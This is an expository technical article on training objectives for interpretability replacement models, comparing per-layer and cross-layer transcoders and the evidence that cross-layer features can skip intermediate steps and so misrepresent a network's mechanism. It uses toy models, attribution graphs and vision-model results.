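# Training objectives and constraints for mechanistically faithful replacement models

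## What a replacement model is trained to do, and what its loss leaves open

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network, usually a language model, in which researchers have swapped some of the original components for learned substitutes that are easier to interpret. Replacement models are used in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what a network does by reverse-engineering its computation. The original components spread their work over thousands of units, and a single unit often has no clear meaning. A good substitute does roughly the same work with perhaps a hundred active units, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or numbers ending in 6. Researchers trace how these units influence one another on a given prompt and offer the resulting circuit as an account of the original network.

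Strictly, though, the circuit is part of the replacement model. A replacement can produce the original network's outputs by a different computation, just as different algorithms can sort a list into the same order. Its circuit then describes something the original doesn't do. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement uses the same intermediate steps as the original to reach its outputs, and depends on its inputs in the same way. Whether to expect a replacement to be faithful depends largely on the loss, the number that training minimizes.

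### The transcoder

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector per token, the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the stream. If $x^\ell$ is the stream as it enters the MLP of layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ is that MLP's output, the stream afterwards is $x^\ell + y^\ell$. Later layers take this running sum as their input, which is why researchers say that layers "read from" the stream and "write to" it.

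The hidden units of an MLP are its neurons, and many of them are active on several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it smears each concept over many neurons. A transcoder is a much wider layer, with few units active at a time, that researchers train to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed without exploring and gave it this form:

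$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each unit, called a feature, has two vectors. Its encoder, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly the feature activates on an input. Its decoder, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is scaled by the activation and added to the output. The training loss for a single layer is the squared error $\|y-\hat{y}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

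Transcoders appeal to circuit researchers because they let features in different layers interact linearly. On one token, an earlier feature with activation $a_i$ and decoder $d_i$ contributes $a_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$ to the input of a later feature with encoder $e_j$. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so researchers can compute the dot product directly from the weights. Sparse autoencoders, the older tool, reconstruct an activation vector from itself, and tracing one of their features to another through an MLP still requires going through all the neurons in between. Transcoder features seem to remain interpretable. In a blind test on one layer of the small open model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

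The move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders also changed what was being modeled, which people were slow to notice. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, points out that sparse autoencoders model representation while transcoders model computation. A sparse autoencoder's features may be awkward to work with, but if they are meaningful and add up to the activations, they don't misrepresent what the activations contain. A transcoder can be sparse, readable and accurate on its training data and still compute the layer's output differently from the layer itself.

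### One layer's output, or every later layer's

The simplest way to replace all the MLPs is to train one transcoder for each, a per-layer transcoder or PLT. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Its features still read the stream at one layer, but they can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With bias terms left out, the two reconstructions of layer $\ell$ are:

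$$\text{PLT:}\quad \hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{CLT:}\quad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

A PLT has to predict the output of layer 3 from features that read at layer 3, while a CLT can also use features that read at layers 1 and 2, each with a separate decoder for layer 3's output. The encoders have the same form in both.

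Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are meant to reduce the redundancy found in per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so layers have to write the same information repeatedly to keep it legible. Several successive layers may also compute one feature jointly, with no intermediate step between them, which is called cross-layer superposition. A PLT represents either case as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features in the PLT version. The CLT collapsed the whole path into features at layer 1.

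They train all of a CLT's encoders and decoders together, on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term is the squared error between the true and predicted MLP outputs, summed over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates feature $i$'s decoders for all the layers it writes to, so its norm measures the total strength of what the feature writes. Multiplying the activation by this norm prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to match, which would not make anything sparser. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and $c$ sets how fast. A strongly active feature therefore adds close to $\lambda$ to the penalty, which makes the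 penalty roughly proportional to the number of active features.

The function that turns encoder outputs into activations also affects sparsity. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so weak activations remain unless a penalty removes them. JumpReLU does the same with a learned threshold for each feature, setting values below it to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others, which fixes the number of active features in advance and makes a sparsity penalty unnecessary.

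The choice matters in practice. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer open model Qwen3-8B-Base with a target of 360 active features per token. The JumpReLU version used a different penalty from the one above, one that fades as the count nears the target. Its count stalled at 452, and 41% of its features were never active in the final check. The TopK versions reached exactly 360, and about 3% of their features were never active. Their loss was squared error plus a small term that revives dead features.

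### How researchers measure a replacement

Two numbers describe how well training has gone on its own terms. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared error divided by the error one would make by always predicting the average output:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar{y}\|^2}$$

A normalised error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, a normalised error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, 30 million features gave an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235. Zhuo and colleagues' best version had an FVU of 27% at an L0 of 360. Even strong replacements therefore miss a good deal of what the MLPs write, and the errors add up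 across layers when the replacement runs by itself. With every MLP swapped out, the 18-layer replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of moderately hard prompts.

To study circuits, researchers usually build an attribution graph for one prompt rather than run the replacement model unaided. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens (each with a score called a logit) and the error terms. There is one error term for each layer and token, a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the predicted one. The edges are direct linear effects, with attention patterns and normalisation held at their values in the original model. The graph's replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features.

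Suppose, for example, that 60% of the influence arriving at a logit comes from one feature and 40% from an error term, and that the feature gets 75% of its own input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from an earlier error term. The replacement score is the share of influence carried by the only error-free path, $0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.45$. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for one example prompt, the CLT scores 0.61 and the PLT 0.37.

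The replacement score measures how much of the replacement's own computation runs through readable parts, not how faithfully it reproduces the original's mechanism. With the error terms in place, the replacement reproduces the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly, whatever mechanism it uses. The score can also rise just because more features are active. Of the four versions Zhuo and colleagues compared, the JumpReLU one had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried training on the score directly in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, but the results were unstable and noisy, so reconstruction error remains the proxy.

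The Jacobian comes closer to capturing mechanism. This matrix of derivatives describes how each output (row) responds to a small change in each input (column). For a ReLU transcoder, it is the sum over active features of the outer product of each feature's decoder and encoder vectors, $\sum_{i\,\text{active}} d_i e_i^{\top}$. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the original layer's Jacobian and the replacement's, with each matrix flattened into a vector.

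Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Replace it with a single feature whose encoder is $(1,1)$ and whose decoder is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. On the input $(1,1)$ the original gives $(1,1)$. The feature has activation 2 and writes $2\times(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is also $(1,1)$. The Jacobians at that input are

$$J_{\text{orig}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{repl}} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

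Flattened into vectors, the two matrices have a dot product of $\tfrac12+0+0+\tfrac12 = 1$ and lengths of $\sqrt2$ and 1, so their alignment is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. Each output depends only on its own input in the original, but equally on both inputs in the replacement. When the input is nudged to $(1.2,\,1)$, the original gives $(1.2,\,1)$ and the replacement gives $(1.1,\,1.1)$.

Cosine similarity between Jacobians ignores scale, so a replacement that responded twice as strongly as the original in every direction would still score 1. The Jacobian of a nonlinear layer also changes with the input, so a score from one input means little without an average over many. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, apply the comparison layer by layer to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. They find that in late layers, keeping only the original MLP's most active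 neurons, with no training, matches its Jacobian at least as well as a trained transcoder does.

### Where mechanism drops out

In the two-input example, the unfaithful replacement has a lower CLT loss than the faithful one on the input $(1,1)$. A faithful replacement with one feature per output has zero squared error and two active features, each with activation 1 and decoder norm 1. With $c=1$, its penalty is $2\lambda\tanh(1)\approx 1.52\lambda$. The unfaithful replacement's single mixed feature also gives zero squared error, but its penalty is $\lambda\tanh(\sqrt2)\approx 0.89\lambda$. Its errors on other inputs would raise its loss on a varied dataset, but a suitable threshold can confine a feature like this to the neighbourhood of one input, where it is accurate and has a low penalty.

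Nothing in the loss counteracts this. The squared error compares outputs at the training inputs, and the penalty adds up how much the features write. Neither term contains a derivative or depends on whether a later result in the replacement is computed from an earlier one. As a result, as Ameisen and colleagues note, even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function and go badly wrong on inputs outside that distribution.

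A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature can unfaithfully skip an intermediate step by writing a later layer's result directly. Suppose layer 3 of the original model derives Denmark from Copenhagen, and layer 8 derives Danish from Denmark. A CLT feature that is active on Copenhagen can write Denmark to layer 3's output and Danish to layer 8's. Both predictions are right, and one active feature has replaced two, but the circuit contains no step from Denmark to Danish. Anyone who used that circuit to predict the effect of suppressing Denmark in the original would be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of skipped step in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known.

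The evidence from a real model is more ambiguous. In the PLT's graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. None of this appears in the CLT's graph. They count this omission as unfaithfulness only to the extent that the underlying model does the same thing, and we can't tell from the PLT's graph whether it does, because a PLT is also a replacement model.

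The other failure does not depend on writing across layers, so PLTs have it too. Within one layer, a feature can memorise a frequent input by activating on that input as a whole and writing the entire correct output, even though the original layer processes the input like any other. Olah calls this a datapoint feature and produces one in a toy model of the absolute-value function.

In the same note, Olah replies to the more alarming versions of this worry. Because researchers replace the model one step at a time, every transcoder starts from the true residual stream and has to predict the true result after a single nonlinearity. It therefore can't delay a computation for five layers or run a wholly different algorithm that reaches the same final output. Olah argues that two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every operation would probably have to be the same program. This seems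 right as a bound, and it is a real difference from training a substitute only on the network's final outputs. Ameisen and colleagues hope for a similar result from per-layer reconstruction and broad training data, but they say they can't guarantee it and have to check afterwards.

But the two computations can still differ greatly within a single layer. The mixed feature above differs from the original while predicting the layer's output perfectly on the input in question, and real transcoders have tens of thousands of features per layer that could do the same. The bound is even weaker for CLTs, because the loss fixes what each layer's output should be, but a CLT may compute that output from the residual stream many layers earlier. In the sorting comparison, the memory would be correct after every operation, but each state would be computed from the unsorted list instead of from the previous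 state. Matching is also only approximate in practice, and the computations can differ further in whatever the replacement fails to reconstruct.

The available measurements fit a bound that holds locally and loosens with distance. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to their error-corrected replacement and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies compounded over later layers. PLTs did about as well on cosine similarity, so confining writes to one layer does not by itself make the effects of a perturbation match. Part of the mismatch may come from the frozen normalisation rather than the features, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

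### What a remedy can cost

Any remedy has to change the architecture or add something to the loss, and either change can worsen reconstruction, sparsity or interpretability. A constraint rules out some solutions, so at a given L0 the lowest achievable error on the training data can only stay the same or rise, and larger error terms leave more of each circuit unreadable. Sparsity falls if one feature can no longer be used in place of two, because more features are then active and the graphs grow. Interpretability has no agreed formula, so researchers estimate it by reading the examples on which a feature is most active or by having a language model do so. A feature that closely matches the original model's computation could still have no clear meaning to a person.

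A fourth drawback is that training takes a lot of compute. For the same number of features, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT, where L is the number of layers in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a 2-million-feature CLT on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours on eight H100s for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Restricting which layers features write to reduces the compute needed, while adding a penalty that requires extra passes through the original network at every training step increases it.

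## Restricting each feature to its own layer

The most direct way to stop features from skipping steps is to let each one write only to its own layer, as a per-layer transcoder (PLT) does. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT features that write Danish at layer 8 must also read the stream there, after layer 3 has added Denmark. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can instead write Danish at layer 8 with a feature that reads the stream at layer 3, before Denmark is added.

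The PLT architecture determines the layer where a result has to be computed, but not which part of the residual stream the computation uses. The stream accumulates, so at layer 8 it probably still contains Copenhagen alongside Denmark, and a layer-8 feature could compute Danish from either one. Whether trained PLTs use the right part has to be tested empirically, which is easiest in a network whose steps researchers already know.

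### A Boolean circuit with known steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) set the weights of such a network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each $+1$ for true or $-1$ for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

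$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 when they match. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. All nine values have their own directions in the stream, so they don't interfere with one another. Three of the 16 possible inputs show how it works:

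| (a, b, c, d) | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row both pairs differ, so the first layer's outputs add up to 2 and the second layer's neuron gives $2-1=1$. In the middle row only one pair differs, so the neuron gives $1-1=0$. Four of the 16 inputs make $i$ equal to 1.

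Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs, and a PLT for comparison. Both reconstructed the network perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure the CLT stopped using its second layer. Its eight live features were all in the first layer and worked as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and each writes the right intermediate values to the first layer's output and the final answer to the second layer's. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the matching intermediate values. On $(1,-1,1,-1)$, a single feature is active and supplies the outputs of both layers. On inputs where the answer is false, two or three features are active, and their contributions to $i$ cancel.

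So the CLT has an L0 of zero in a layer whose only neuron is active on a quarter of the inputs. If someone deletes that neuron from the original network, nothing writes $i$ and the network can no longer answer. The CLT's circuit doesn't show this, because it contains no path from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to $i$. The PLT's second layer matched the original neuron, because its encoder had nonzero weights only on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its features were active only when the answer was true.

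The PLT learned a faithful solution here, but nothing in its training objective favoured that solution over an unfaithful one. The second layer could instead have had four features, one for each true input, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$. Exactly one of the four is active on each true input, with activation 1, and none is active on the other 12 inputs. Together they reproduce $i$ perfectly on all 16 inputs without using the first layer's computation. A faithful feature that computes $e+f+g+h-1$ is active on the same four inputs at the same strength, so the two solutions have the same reconstruction error, L0 and sparsity penalty. Olah's datapoint features show that training can also settle on an unfaithful solution within a single layer.

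The toy model is also kind to lookup tables. With 32 features per layer and 16 inputs, the CLT had enough features to memorise every input twice over. A language model sees far too many different inputs for that, and Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts of this sort may be infeasible there. Their reason for expecting some skipping anyway is an asymmetry in the price. A shallow network can approximate a deep one but usually needs many more units, which ought to make shortcuts expensive. In a CLT, however, giving an already active feature one more decoder adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature would, so most of the cost of a shortcut disappears. (Their own preferred fix is to change that price rather than to give up cross-layer writes.)

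When the team posted the work online, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader asked for inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, and suggested trying values other than $+1$ and $-1$. The four-feature table above would fail this way on $(2,-1,1,1)$. The original gives $e=2$ and $i=1$, but none of the table's features is active, so the table gives 0. The team liked the test but replied that faithfulness is the stronger requirement, because two models could multiply correctly everywhere, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Another reader asked why the circuit should matter if a one-layer CLT could get this task entirely right. The team answered that people train a CLT to learn how the original solved the task, and the original used two steps.

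The disagreement seems smaller if interventions count as unfamiliar inputs. The two multiplication methods give the same product for the same numbers, but they respond differently if someone changes a partial sum. Researchers use circuits largely to predict the effects of such changes, so a circuit with a missing step will mislead them even if its outputs are always right.

### Signs of skipping in language models

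No one knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs that CLTs move computation into early layers. They trained a CLT and a PLT on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer, and tuned both to about 12 to 15 active features per layer (L0). A PLT's layers can be trained separately, but they trained them together on a summed loss to keep the two setups as similar as possible. L0 was similar across the PLT's layers, but in the CLT it was much higher in the first layer, often more than three times the value in later layers.

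The matched PLT rules out the possibility that the CLT's L0 is uneven simply because GPT-2's early activations need more features. However, CLTs are meant to merge repeated features into one early feature, and doing that correctly would also shift active features towards the start of the network. The uneven L0 shows that the CLT merges features, but some or all of that merging could be correct.

The second experiment used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. For each graph, the team added up the positive edge weights by the layer of the source feature and computed the share that comes from layers 0 to $n$:

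$$C(n)=\frac{\sum_{\ell\le n}\sum_{\epsilon\in E_\ell} w_\epsilon}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{\epsilon\in E_\ell} w_\epsilon}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of edges leaving features in layer $\ell$, and $w_\epsilon$ is the weight of an edge. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised sequences, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet. The write-up gives their number as 60 in the text and 45 in a figure caption. With the PLT, $C(n)$ rose roughly linearly, so every layer contributed a comparable amount. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

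This result is more dramatic than the one for GPT-2 and harder to interpret. The PLT came from Google's Gemma Scope collection and the CLT from a different group, so the two may differ in more than which layers their features can write to. The measure also favours early layers by construction. As Ameisen and colleagues explain, an edge from a CLT feature combines the effects of all its decoders, so whatever a layer-1 feature writes at layer 15 counts as a contribution from layer 1. It would be surprising if a 26-layer model did almost everything that matters in its first two layers.

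The third piece of evidence, a single case, is the most informative because it involves interventions. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short software licence, and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the PLT's graph, two groups of late-layer features produce this prediction together. One promotes every form of the word, including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, such as "edit" or "build". Both groups promote "sell", which has a probability close to 100%.

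The verb-list features also activate on some verb lists outside the licence. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of the verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. Steering them with a factor of −0.7 made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence with a similar list, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "licensing".

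The team could not find a counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph. That graph had a feature that promotes "sell" and another active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs, but both connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that encode individual tokens or are active nearly all the time. Someone using the CLT would conclude that Gemma looks up the memorised text, whereas the PLT suggests that Gemma relies on ordinary grammar throughout, with memorisation as a small correction. The two accounts imply different behaviour if someone rewords the licence.

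Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right. Gemma might really use a shallow lookup for memorised text, in which case the PLT would have invented the intermediate structure. The steering result is some evidence against this, since it shows that the verb-list directions can change Gemma's choice of word even on the licence itself. It doesn't establish that Gemma relies on them there without steering, because pushing activations along a direction can change an output that the direction normally has little effect on. An online commenter objected that the case only shows a CLT missing one middle-layer feature. The team replied that missing such features is what they claim the loss encourages, and said they were working on more cases. There is still only one case, and the published abstract calls the language-model evidence preliminary.

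A shortcut in a graph can also reflect one that the model itself uses. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features become active and lead to features that promote Austin, but other paths run straight from Dallas to Austin. A model that has often seen the two city names together may well use both routes at once. A good replacement model should keep the routes distinct, and a CLT that absorbs the longer one into the shorter would misrepresent even a model that does use a shortcut.

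### What per-layer features cost

The drawback of the extra steps in PLTs is that features are repeated across layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features are present in five successive layers, and a third, computed from them, is present in the last three. One shared dictionary needs three features to represent this, while separate dictionaries for each layer need $5+5+3=13$ and many arrows, most of which only show that a feature causes itself one layer later. According to Draye and colleagues, such duplicates are part of the reason that real attribution graphs grow to hundreds of nodes.

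Long chains are also fragile. If a PLT fails to learn one link in a chain of Copenhagen features, a researcher tracing backwards from the output cannot get past the missing link, even if the PLT learned every earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. They also measured path length, the average number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by influence. For one analogy prompt, it was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with a PLT, each with 10 million features.

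Path length may explain much of the gap in replacement scores. On the prompt for which the CLT scored 0.61 and the PLT 0.37, their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Completeness gives partial credit because it measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from something other than error terms. The replacement score gives no partial credit, so a longer path has more chances to fail. If each step keeps a share of the influence equal to the completeness score, paths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps should keep about $0.80^{2.3}\approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match to the replacement scores is partly luck. But it suggests that the PLT's individual steps were nearly as well explained as the CLT's, and that its paths had more of them.

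Removing duplicates shortens paths and raises the replacement score, but so does skipping a real intermediate step. A CLT that misrepresented the model in the way Lange and colleagues describe would therefore look better on both measures, which complicates any comparison based on them.

With that caveat, CLTs usually perform better than PLTs. Averaging over 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved graph scores more than any other change of method. CLTs also beat PLTs on reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated ratings of feature interpretability. When both were trained with the same amount of compute, CLTs had a smaller advantage, doing better on some measures and about equally well on others.

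PLTs and CLTs perform about equally on the one comparison that tests mechanism more directly, Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation test. The PLT had the lower normalised error one layer later, but over several layers, errors built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs than in the CLTs. The team suggests that the CLT's shorter paths may help here. If CLTs constantly skipped steps that matter, one might expect them to do clearly worse on this test, and they don't. However, the test averages over many perturbations, so a few missing intermediate features could have little effect on the total.

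PLTs are easier to check by intervention because each feature writes to only one layer. Suppose a CLT feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the layer-2 result causes the layer-3 result. A researcher who adds the feature's decoder vectors at both layers and lets the model run will count part of the effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues compute the altered MLP outputs once for a chosen range of layers, hold them fixed, and let the change spread only after the range ends. The result then depends on the chosen range and omits effects that should arise within it. Lange and colleagues often found steering harder with CLTs, though they had expected it to be easier because each concept has a single feature.

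Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the architectures more evenly. They trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small for 100 million tokens each, matching the number of parameters instead of the number of features, so the CLTs had a quarter as many features as the PLTs. At the same L0, CLTs still tended to have higher replacement scores, and the order was the same on Llama 3.2 1B, but the team described the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". PLTs also need less memory to train, because their layers can be trained one at a time, whereas a CLT has to hold all of its decoders in memory at once.

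The same team tested whether CLTs do better because later MLPs mostly carry information forward linearly. They trained skip PLTs, which add a linear map from each MLP's input to its output, with no sparsity penalty. An earlier feature's output passes through the linear maps of later layers, so the feature in effect has decoders there too. If the explanation is right, skip PLTs should do about as well as CLTs. On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0 but no significant advantage in replacement score, possibly because the linear maps also carry errors forward. On Llama they helped somewhat, but less than a CLT did. The team left open why cross-layer connections help and what they correspond to in the original model. This gap matters because skipping steps is one possible source of the benefit.

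In vision models the advantage largely disappears. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text labels. It represents an image as one token for each patch plus a summary token, whose final vector determines the label. They replaced all 12 MLP layers with transcoders that keep 128 features active, and let each replaced layer work from the output of the ones before it. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP:

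| Dataset | Original | PLT, summary token only | CLT, summary token only | PLT, all tokens | CLT, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.40 | 61.74 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.46 | 80.86 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are more accurate by less than half a point when only the summary token is replaced, and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are more accurate by 0.4 to 2.8 points when every token is replaced. Restricting features to their own layer therefore need not make a replacement perform worse. Accuracy doesn't measure mechanism, so these results don't show which architecture is more faithful.

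Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much of each layer's reconstruction comes from features at that layer and each earlier one. For patch tokens, most of it came from the layer itself, which may be why cross-layer writes added so little. For the summary token, it came from layers across the network. They attribute this to CLIP, in which the summary token gathers information over many layers, but it could equally be due to the CLT, whose early features can write directly to the summary token's late-layer values. To check their scores, they deleted the contribution of the highest-scoring source layer, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54% to 74.94%. But they deleted it from the CLT's reconstruction, so the drop shows that the CLT depends on that layer, not whether CLIP does.

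### When a feature really does span several layers

The argument for CLTs is that the repetition of features in a PLT can itself be unfaithful, and is not just an inconvenience that comes with a more faithful graph.

Two successive layers compute $y_1=\mathrm{MLP}_1(x)$ and $y_2=\mathrm{MLP}_2(x+y_1)$. If the second layer makes little use of $y_1$, the two layers work nearly in parallel, both reading $x$ and adding their results together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues argue that this arrangement will often be useful, because a model has many layers and many useful computations need only one step. Superposition already spreads a feature over many neurons, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop at the edge of a layer. Several layers would then act as one large MLP, and the natural unit of description would be a feature that belongs to all of them.

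A PLT has to represent the shared feature with a separate piece in each layer, and it may also get the relationship between the pieces wrong. The first piece is already in the residual stream when the second layer reads it, and it correlates perfectly with the concept, so an encoder in the second layer can use it as a signal even if the original layer ignores it. The graph then shows the first piece causing the second, although in the original model they contribute independently to the same result. In that case, the CLT's single feature describes the model more faithfully, and the causal chain in the PLT is an artefact.

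How often this happens is much less clear. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tested for shared structure with crosscoders, sparse dictionaries that read from and write to several layers at once. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate sparse autoencoders with the same total number of features, so the layers share a great deal. Some of this overlap must come from the residual stream, which the dictionaries modelled and which carries most of its contents from one layer to the next. Many features grew gradually over several layers, as expected if the layers computed them jointly, but the team noted that a feature produced at one layer and amplified at the next would look the same. They described the results as preliminary and warned that a causal account based on such features probably differs from the model's actual mechanism.

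The later paper *fmxcoders* reports that standard crosscoders spread their decoder weights evenly across layers, yet on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. This may not carry over to CLTs, whose features read from a single layer by design, but it does mean that decoder weights spread across many layers are poor evidence that the original model's computation spans many layers.

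To tell joint computation from a sequence of steps, Lange and colleagues propose an experiment on the original model that removes only the first layer's effect on the second layer's input. The researcher runs the second layer on $x$ instead of $x+y_1$ but leaves $y_1$ in the stream for later layers, so the stream after both layers is $x+y_1+\mathrm{MLP}_2(x)$. Deleting a neuron isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, because it would make the output worse in both.

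Blocking $y_1$ from reaching the second layer changes little if the layers work in parallel, because the second layer never needed it. If the second layer transforms an intermediate result from the first, its output disappears. In the Boolean network, this intervention leaves the last neuron with $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1)=0$ on every input, so the network still gets the 12 false cases right but fails on all four true ones. This shows that the network computes its answer in two steps and that the CLT's one-step circuit is wrong, without relying on how the weights were chosen.

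Amplification is an intermediate case. Suppose the first layer writes Copenhagen, and the second reads it and writes it again to make it stronger. If the second layer can't read the first layer's output, Copenhagen is still in the stream but weaker, and whether the model keeps its answer depends on how strong a signal later layers need. Because the second layer depends on the first, a PLT's chain of Copenhagen features would be accurate, if tedious. A CLT that merges the chain omits this causal link but keeps the concept, and most researchers would probably accept that in exchange for a readable graph.

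Lange and colleagues suggest treating the second layer as computing a new concept if its output is largely orthogonal to the direction the first layer writes in. This works in their toy model, where every value has its own fixed direction. It is less reliable in real models, because the same feature can change direction between layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues found that the directions of most crosscoder features drifted substantially across layers, and that some features stayed strong throughout the model while their directions changed rapidly. Two orthogonal writes could therefore represent two different concepts, such as Copenhagen and then Denmark, or the same concept twice.

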